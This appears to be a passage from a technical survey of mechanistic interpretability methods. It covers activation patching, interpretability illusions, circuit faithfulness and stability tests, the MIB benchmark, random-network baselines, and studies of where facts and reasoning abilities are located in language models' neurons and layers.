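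Suppose a patch acts on two units, one that varies with the input but has no influence on the output, and another that can influence the output but never varies. The patch uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) calls this an interpretability illusion, because the experimenter seems to have found where the model stores a variable but has actually activated a dormant pathway.

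They found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for the signal that indicates which name comes first. The table shows how much each patch at the final token, either after layer 8 or within that layer's MLP, reduced the logit difference. At a 100% reduction, the model on average has no preference between the names, and above 100% it favours the other name.

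| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP layer, most of the direction's effect depends on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole activation does not transfer the signal at all. A trained search also found an even more effective direction after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, so such a search can succeed even where the model has learned nothing.

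Patching along similar directions changed the facts that GPT-2 XL recalled. This may help explain why fact edits can succeed in layers that tracing does not identify. Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common wherever an unused MLP layer lies between two components that pass information through the residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label, though Geiger also co-wrote the earlier paper. They object mainly that the test also classes clearly sound directions as illusions. In the toy network, the third unit actually carries the signal, and patching it changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But part of that unit's direction lies where the output weights cancel out. When this part is removed, as the test requires, the patch changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the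 test classes the unit as an illusion.

They also question the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of prompts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction could have been fitted just to produce that one answer.

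The objection to the test is sound, and a large drop after removing the ignored part is not enough to dismiss a direction. But the comparison with the whole activation does not rely on that test. If the MLP layer carried the signal, replacing its entire activation should have transferred it. Wu and colleagues also found hardly any name-position information in the MLP layers in their own experiments. Both sides therefore agree that the signal is not in this layer, and disagree mainly about whether a partial change in the logits was ever a good reason to think it was.

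Grant and colleagues showed how a patch can combine natural values into an unnatural state. They also compared natural and altered activations for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching learned directions. All three methods moved activations measurably outside their normal range. The researchers stress that this does not make the methods invalid. But even when such a shift leaves the output unchanged, it may matter for claims about what happens inside the later layers.

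In one small hand-built network, adding the average difference changes the classification as intended, but in one of the two cases the entire effect comes through a unit that is inactive on every natural input. In an extended version, the patched network gives the intended class in some contexts, but in others it gives an unrelated third class that the unpatched network would not choose there. An experimenter who tested only the first group of contexts would call the patch a success.

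Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to the direction search to keep patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought them closer without lowering accuracy. In simpler synthetic tests, directions that kept activations closer to natural ones also worked better on new data. The researchers have no general way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful.

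### What to do in practice

The experimenter should patch in both directions. For the heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 288 patched runs per prompt pair instead of 144, and the two unpatched runs needed to calculate the interaction are already available. The shortlist should include components that score highly in either direction. A large denoising effect with a small noising effect suggests that other components can compensate for this one. A large noising effect with a small denoising effect suggests that the component depends on others. Either pattern is a reason to investigate further, because different relationships between heads can produce interactions of the same sign.

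Components that seem to do the same job need to be patched together. If performance drops by more than the sum of the drops from patching them separately, they probably overlap, and if it drops by less, one probably depends on the other. Testing every pair in a shortlist of 26 takes 325 runs per prompt pair. Testing every possible group would take about 67 million, so the experimenter has to use other evidence, such as similar attention patterns, to choose larger groups. Repeating the sweep after removing a group is also worthwhile, and Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way.

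Varying the counterfactual means using at least one corrupted prompt close to the clean one and another that removes more of the relevant information. A component identified with only one of them may still affect the behaviour, but any claim about it should be reported with the prompts used.

Replacing activations with zeros changes the size of the residual stream most, which is another reason to take replacement values from real prompts. If normalisation may be hiding an effect, the experimenter can hold its divisor at the clean value and patch again. A learned direction needs more checks. The experimenter can compare it with a patch of the whole activation, test it on prompts not used in the search, and, where possible, look for it in the residual stream, where no other route bypasses the patch.

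## Testing whether the located components are the right ones

A sweep produces a ranked list of components. To explain how the model produces a behaviour from this list, a researcher chooses a cut-off, calls the components above it the circuit, and must then show that the circuit produces the behaviour. The individual scores are not enough evidence for this, because components interact and a set's effect is not the sum of its members' effects. The tests therefore intervene on the whole circuit or on everything outside it.

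### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The experimenter leaves the circuit running on the clean prompt and replaces everything else, usually with values from a corrupted prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

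where *m* is the logit difference and *m*(nothing) is its value after the experimenter has replaced every component. A score of 1 means that the circuit and the full model have the same logit difference.

In GPT-2 small, for example, corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while corrupting only the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit lowered it by 1.44. Leaving the circuit uncorrupted therefore preserved 2.24 of the 3.68, a faithfulness of 0.61.

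Another test is to remove the circuit by corrupting it. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) defines a "kill" score as the drop in logit difference from corrupting the circuit, divided by the drop from corrupting every candidate component. Corrupting the 26 heads of the same circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting every candidate component lowered it by 3.68, which gives a kill score of 1.29. The model depends heavily on these heads, but on their own they reproduce only about three-fifths of the behaviour.

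Wang and colleagues added two further criteria when they described this circuit. Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task, including backup components. To test it, the experimenter removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model, and checks whether the two still behave alike. Minimality requires every component in the circuit to matter. Removing each one must change the result, at least after some group of the others has been removed.

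*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network in which these criteria give different results. Two units, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing a unit sets it to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly, so each has a faithfulness of 1. But {A} is incomplete, because removing A from it leaves no working unit, while the full network still gives the right output through B. {A, B} is complete, and it is also minimal, since removing B changes the output once A is gone.

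Neither more faithfulness data nor a preference for small circuits can help the experimenter choose between {A} and {B}, but another kind of intervention can rule out both. If the experimenter sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0. Only {A, B} predicts the result of every such intervention. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

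A full test of completeness would cover every subset of the circuit, which is impractical for 26 heads, so researchers can test only a sample. Mueller and colleagues assess minimality more simply by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes, which rewards methods that find small, faithful circuits.

### How much the result depends on the method

Faithfulness depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the components outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned of this in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), and it still applies to newer methods. In a test of *CircuitKIT* on the indirect-object task, the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both scored a perfect 1.000 for recovering the behaviour by patching. When the researchers instead set those outside components to zero, EAP's circuit scored 0.883 and EAP-IG's scored 0.698. Both circuits contained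 only 60% of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, so even a perfect score does not mean two methods agree on the components.

The choice of prompts matters too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied circuits from EAP-IG and related methods in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets by bootstrapping (resampling the original prompts with replacement) and repeated the whole search on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both.

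| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at an index of 0.561 and about 89% at 0.8. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum index of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, for calling a circuit stable.

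Part of the instability comes from the model. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect varied between prompts by about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty in the mean to about 5%, which is precise enough for strong edges but not for those near the cut-off. Gradient estimates varied more, often by more than their mean.

The method's settings can affect the circuit it finds even more than the data does. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the task of completing a span of years, using two combinations of averaging rule and replacement value. One combination gave a circuit of 10 edges and the other a circuit of 28. The two circuits shared 3 edges. Each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so faithfulness is no basis for preferring either.

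Some of the other comparisons are less informative because the circuits were poor. On the indirect-object task in the same model, seven settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, each of which disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The variation among them is therefore weak evidence about circuits that do match the full model's behaviour.

Other search methods have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC found substantially different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares EAP-IG's circuits with ACDC's at equal size and reports an overlap of 0.60 in a model with 70 million parameters and 0.28 in one with 1.4 billion.

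Variation in the circuits found for a task sometimes reflects real differences in the model's computation. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits, so researchers should search each template separately. A circuit found on a mixture may be an average that doesn't match the circuit for any single template.

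### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so that researchers could compare methods on the same prompts with the same measures. It uses the indirect-object task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenge set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The small models cannot do every task, which leaves 12 combinations of model and task.

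In the circuit track, each method ranks the model's edges or components. The evaluators then build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and replace everything outside each circuit with values from a matched prompt. They plot faithfulness against size and summarise the curve in two ways.

- **CPR**, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
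- **CMD**, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that the circuit matches the full model at every size.

CPR and CMD can rank circuits differently because faithfulness has no upper limit. For example, a circuit that leaves out GPT-2 small's Negative Name Movers can favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. This overshoot improves the circuit's CPR score but worsens its CMD score. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help with a task, and CMD to finding everything the model does on it.

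In the original results, a version of EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. Its CMD was 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits. Patching every edge exactly did not always do better than the estimates. It had the best CMD for GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also suspect interaction effects.

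Several methods have since improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores from four methods and raised CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another discarded edges whose effects changed sign between resamples, which lowered EAP-IG's CMD on the same task in Qwen from 0.02 to 0.01 but raised it on multiple-choice questions in Llama from 0.14 to 0.45. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), relevance patching had the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two.

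The largest jump came from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026), which trained a ranking of edges directly by repeatedly keeping a random number of the top edges and adjusting the ranking to preserve the right answer. It took first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for this reason, and because it gives most weight to large circuits. Random rankings get about 0.25 only because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

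A month later, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested the released Matryoshka circuits built from whole heads and MLP layers, and found that the circuits' lead on CPR came mostly from overshoot. Over the 12 combinations, these circuits had an average CMD of about 0.92, worse than the 0.68 to 0.75 for random edge circuits in the original benchmark. The researchers' own method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of components do the most damage when corrupted. Its average CMD was about 0.24, and its circuits also had higher kill scores. Matryoshka circuits still reached good faithfulness at smaller sizes. Each method does best on the test closest to its training objective, so as of late 2026 no method leads on every test.

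High scores on the benchmark also do not guarantee that a method has found the right components, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models. Mueller and colleagues therefore included a small model they had trained to use a known circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.81 at identifying the circuit's edges, while exact edge patching scored 0.28.

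### Consistency and specificity

A faithful circuit may still describe a behaviour poorly if it differs from prompt to prompt, or if the model uses the same components for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both possibilities on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, the colour questions, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC. It used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters each.

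For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They did this once for whole attention heads and MLP layers, and again for single neurons.

- **Reuse** is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
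- **Necessity** is the extra accuracy lost when the experimenter sets the task's circuit to zero, compared with a random set that has the same number of each type of component. They divide it by the model's normal accuracy and measure it on 200 new prompts.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when the experimenter removes its own circuit, minus the average it loses when the experimenter removes another task's circuit.

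| | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Removing the circuit for addition damages science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions does. Neuron circuits are specific to their task but vary between prompts, with reuse of only 3.9%. That still amounts to about 1,200 reused neurons per prompt in a model with 300,000, and these neurons matter, since necessity was higher at the neuron level than for heads and MLP layers on most tasks. The indirect-object task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Boolean logic had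 high reuse but low necessity at the level of heads and layers, so a component that recurs on every prompt may still do little for the task.

The specificity is low because the circuits for different tasks overlap. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an index of 0.23, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

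Most of the shared components are MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the token that marks the beginning of the text, as many heads do when they contribute nothing. Li and Subramani also separated each pair of circuits into shared and unshared parts. The unshared part was clearly task-specific only for addition. Removing it eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and an average of 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

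In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

Switching off a whole MLP layer is a blunt intervention that would probably harm almost any task. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions, but corrupted values from a matched prompt would remove less. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues used these, restricted the search to attention heads, and measured specificity as

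net = kill on the task (at most 1) − average kill on other tasks (counting negative values as 0)

If removing a circuit gives a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and 0.2, 0.4 and 0 on three others, the net score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Across 15 combinations of model and task, ranking heads by their exact noising scores gave an average net score of 0.47, almost the same as JuntaLearner's 0.48 with one configuration per model. Ranking heads by the size of their EAP-IG scores gave only 0.20. So small sets of heads can be fairly specific when the experimenter removes only what differs between two prompts. The poor result for EAP-IG agrees with Li and Subramani, who used it for their least specific circuits.

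Neither study supports the assumption that a behaviour has its own part of the model. Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may be how models generalise, in which case the shared components deserve study for their own sake. But reuse makes it risky to switch off a circuit to remove one behaviour.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. A scan contains so many measurements that some will correlate with anything by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

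A sweep tests so many components that some will appear significant by chance. With a significance threshold of 5%, a model with 1,024 heads will yield about 51 "significant" heads even if none has any effect. Statistical corrections for the number of comparisons remove most of these false positives.

A harder case is an effect that is real but does not come from anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT, where probes on every layer classified film reviews as positive or negative far more accurately than chance. The researchers then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers 100 times and trained new probes each time. At no layer were the probes on the real model significantly more accurate than those on the randomised versions. The words in a review carry much of its sentiment, and random layers preserve enough of that information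 for a probe to classify the review.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on networks that lack the mechanism in question. If *B* such networks serve as the comparison, then

*p* = (1 + number of comparison networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 networks the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

These experiments test probes rather than circuits. For circuits, the paper cites earlier work that exhaustively searched toy models and found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks. The nearest evidence from a language model comes from Makelov and colleagues, who searched for a direction in a randomised MLP layer and found one.

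A fully randomised network can be a poor baseline for testing a circuit. It does not perform the task, so *m*(full model) and *m*(nothing) are nearly equal, and dividing by their difference gives meaningless faithfulness scores. Researchers can instead randomise a single block, use a partly trained copy of the model, or shuffle the labels that define the behaviour. Each rules out a different explanation. For example, if a partly trained copy that cannot yet do the task yields an equally convincing circuit, the circuit does not explain the ability.

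### Negative controls

A random network tests the analysis as a whole, while a negative control tests a particular patch by changing one thing that should matter and checking that the effect disappears. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gives a good example of a negative control.

The task is to continue a pattern of arbitrary words. In the ABA rule the third word repeats the first, and in the ABB rule it repeats the second. Gemma 2-2B follows the ABA rule on 17% of prompts after one example and on 99% after ten. Earlier research had described a circuit with three stages: abstraction heads represent each word by its place in the pattern, induction heads predict which place comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the word. Wessel copied these heads' outputs from a donor prompt with ten examples into prompts with one example or none.

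Wessel first chose the heads with a test that corrects for the number of comparisons. Each head has a patching score for every prompt pair. The test flips the sign of each pair's scores at random, averages the scores for each head, and records the highest average across all heads. After 5,000 repetitions, a head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

Wessel then ran two controls. One patched the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, and the other used a donor prompt that followed the same rule but with entirely different words. The table shows accuracy on the ABA rule.

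| Patch | Gemma, no examples | Gemma, one example | Llama-3.1-8B, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 16.5% | 59.5% |
| All circuit heads | 56.0% | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| Same number of random heads | 0.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| Induction heads, donor with the same words | 31.0% | 70.5% | 83.0% |
| Induction heads, donor with different words | 23.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% |

In Gemma, patching random heads does not help, so the improvement depends on which heads Wessel patched. In Llama, patching random heads raises accuracy by 7 points, so only the other 28 points of the 35-point improvement can count as evidence for the circuit. A stricter control would also draw the random heads from the same layers as the circuit's heads, because a late head can affect the answer more directly than an early one.

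The donor with different words tests whether the patch just carries the answer across, which it cannot do if the answer does not appear in the donor. In Llama, patching the induction heads works equally well with either donor, which is strong evidence that they carry the rule. In Gemma, the effect with different words is about 70% as large, so these heads seem to also carry some information about the particular words.

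Given the same two words and no examples in the prompt, Gemma repeated the first word after a patch from an ABA donor and the second after a patch from an ABB donor. The prompt was identical in both cases, so the patch must have caused the difference.

### A checklist

1. Fix the prompts, the output measure and the replacement value before the search, and keep some prompts aside for testing.
2. Correct the threshold for the number of components in the sweep.
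3. Measure faithfulness at several circuit sizes on the unused prompts, and treat scores well above 1 as a mismatch with the model.
4. Remove the circuit, and compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size, component types and layers.
5. Repeat both tests with a second replacement value.
6. Resample the prompts at least 100 times and report how much the circuits overlap. If a method scores each component separately, the stored scores are enough and no new patches are needed. If the overlap is low, claim only the components that keep recurring.
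7. Remove the circuit and test several unrelated tasks.
8. Patch from donors that share the supposed content but not the answer.
9. Run the whole search on at least 20 comparison networks that lack the mechanism.

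## Where behaviours have been found

A component with a large patching effect may be a store, a route or a switch. A store's weights contain the information needed for the answer, such as the city where a landmark stands. A route carries information from other components. A switch turns a behaviour on or off without supplying its content, such as a head that makes a model agree with the user on any subject. A large patching effect is enough to call a component a route, but calling it a store or a switch requires further evidence.

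### Facts in GPT-2 XL

In the best-known study, from 2022, Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They used 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, in the style of "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". They added noise to the subject's token vectors, drawing new noise ten times for each prompt. This lowered the correct answer's probability from 27% by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored clean activations and measured how much of the lost probability each one recovered.

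| Restored activations | Token | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | Last of the subject | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers around layer 17 | Last of the subject | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers around layer 32 | Last of the prompt | 8.0 |

The late attention site was expected, because the model makes its prediction at the final token. The earlier site was a new finding, as restoring one vector at the subject's last token recovers almost half of the lost probability, even though the model computes that vector without access to the later words that specify a location.

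Meng and colleagues then tested whether the MLP layers are necessary at this site. They restored the residual stream at one layer but kept that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring one of the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring a higher layer worked almost as well as before. The MLP layers in between must therefore turn the subject's early representation into something that later layers need. When they kept the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead, they found no such difference between lower and higher layers.

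Meng and colleagues interpreted this as storage because earlier research had described MLP layers as memories, in which the first matrix detects a pattern in the incoming vector and the second adds an output associated with that pattern. They proposed that the middle MLP layers detect the subject and add stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers then copies this information to the final token. They conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact.

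The experiment with frozen MLP outputs is good evidence that these layers compute something rather than only passing information along. They may look up "Seattle", or they may build a general description of the Space Needle from which later heads select the city once the prompt indicates that a city is needed. Tracing cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The site is also much larger than it looks on a heat map. Single MLP layers had negligible effects, so the map shows windows of ten layers, each containing 64,000 neurons. The site also varies between facts. Patching an MLP window at the best fixed location raised the right answer's probability to 15.0% on average, while patching at the best location for each prompt raised it to 23.6%. Some of this gap comes from choosing the highest of many noisy values, but Meng and colleagues also show individual facts whose decisive state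 is not at the subject's last token.

### The same test in other model families

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 correctly recalled facts for each. In GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers at the subject's last token had large effects, as in the original work. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention layers at that token had larger effects than the MLP layers.

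Choe and colleagues also restored a state while keeping one type of layer corrupted. In GPT and LLaMA, corrupting the early MLP layers removed much of the recovery. In the Qwen-based models, corrupting the early attention layers removed very little of it, even when they targeted the layer where attention's effect was most concentrated. The two tests therefore seem to give conflicting results about whether attention matters.

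Choe and colleagues argue that the second test did not suppress attention properly. They replaced it with a knockout, setting the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token. They counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next tokens resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. By this measure, early attention did matter more than the MLP layers in the Qwen-based models.

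It is also possible that both tests are right. A name like "Space Needle" spans several tokens, and attention has to carry information from the earlier tokens to the last one before the model can identify the subject. Restoring the output of the attention layer that does this would restore the subject's identity, and with it the answer. Once a restored state already contains the whole name, corrupting attention would do little harm. Early attention would then assemble the name rather than supply facts about the subject. The knockout cannot rule this out, because a model that can no longer identify the subject will also produce fewer related words.

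Meng and colleagues had seen a milder form of the same pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They suggested that models with fewer layers may have to gather the name in one or two layers. But depth cannot be the whole explanation, because the LLaMA model that Choe and colleagues discuss in most detail has 16 layers and follows the GPT pattern, while the Qwen model has 28 and does not.

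### Facts spread over neurons

Layer-level sweeps cannot show whether a fact depends on a few neurons or on thousands. To investigate this, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact, so their role can still be interpreted.

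The method covers what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects share only the name. An automatically generated description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John".

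Many researchers had given up on neurons as units of explanation because neurons can respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

These results can fit the 2022 map, because a site that spans few layers and token positions can still contain tens of thousands of neurons. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that each fact has its own store. The "John" neuron helps to produce two unrelated facts, so its weights contain a reusable part of an answer rather than the facts themselves. Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall a fact through several paths. A noising sweep of single neurons may therefore miss most of what recall depends on.

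### Circuits made of neurons

Some behaviours need few neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the AI research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, maps subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. The model has to choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers", where "like" is correct, not "likes". For each of four sentence types, the researchers ranked neurons on 300 prompt pairs, then tested the highest-ranked ones on another 40.

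About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice. A circuit of about 200 neurons, selected by relevance patching, reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly when the researchers replaced the other neurons' activations with averages. Removing the circuit eliminated almost all of the behaviour. The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units, but it is still a tiny fraction of the model's neurons.

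Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP layers' output vectors. The researchers think this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to give individual neurons distinct roles, while nothing comparable separates the output coordinates. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

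Subject-verb agreement is an easy behaviour to locate. The answer depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural, and in GPT-2 small, noising and denoising scores for the task agree almost perfectly, so there is little interaction between components to make locating it harder. The circuit consists only of MLP neurons, so it doesn't show how attention heads carry the subject's number to the verb.

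A second task in the same paper is closer to factual recall. Given a city, the model has to name the capital of its state, for example by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as the step from city to state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer. This is better evidence than an attribution score alone, because it shows that later layers use the intermediate result. The neurons carry the state's name, and may also store the link between city and state.

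Researchers disagree about whether neuron maps will remain manageable in larger models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts on each forward pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have one main role. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy.

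*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A complete neuron-level account of a behaviour will therefore probably get longer as models grow, even if each entry is easy to read.

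### Neurons for different kinds of thinking

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for whole families of abilities by using attribution patching to score every MLP neuron in six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks came from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

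Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. The overlap between two tasks' neurons averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. If these figures are Jaccard indices, as in the paper's main overlap diagram, tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons on average, and tasks in different domains about 6%.

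The scores are only estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the neurons. During one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with values from the alternative version of each problem. The table shows the average loss of accuracy.

| Domain that the neurons came from | Tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
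| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These results agree with Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of neurons are much more specific to a task than circuits of heads and whole MLP layers. In the larger models too, the four domains mostly use different neurons in the same middle-to-late layers, so a sweep over layers would have located all four abilities in the same place. Language is a partial exception, because many of its neurons are in the early layers.

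Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to words about people or objects rather than to reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of such words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because attribution patching has little behaviour to measure in a model that cannot do the task. The paper's direct controls for similarity between prompts are more convincing. With these controls, the overlap between neurons still contains information about the domains that similar wording does not explain.

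These results are strong evidence of separate routes, but they don't show that the neurons form a reasoning module or where the reasoning takes place. Most of a task's top neurons are not shared even with other tasks in the same domain. The intervention also replaces the information that distinguishes one answer from the other, so it would disrupt neurons that only carry this information as much as neurons that work out the answer.

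### Anchoring

Owusu and colleagues mapped anchoring, which is a habit rather than an ability. They placed a sentence about a slot machine showing a number before each of 100 factual questions, then compared each prompt with a copy in which a string of X's replaced the number. Each question appeared with its nine options in four different orders, which gave 400 prompt pairs for low numbers and 400 for high ones. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

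The size of the anchoring effect varied widely. In instruction-tuned Qwen, a low anchor reduced the logit difference between the right answer and the anchor's option by 3.69, and a high anchor reduced it by 7.10. In base Llama, the reductions were only 0.12 and 0.31. The faithfulness scores for base Llama therefore depend on very small differences.

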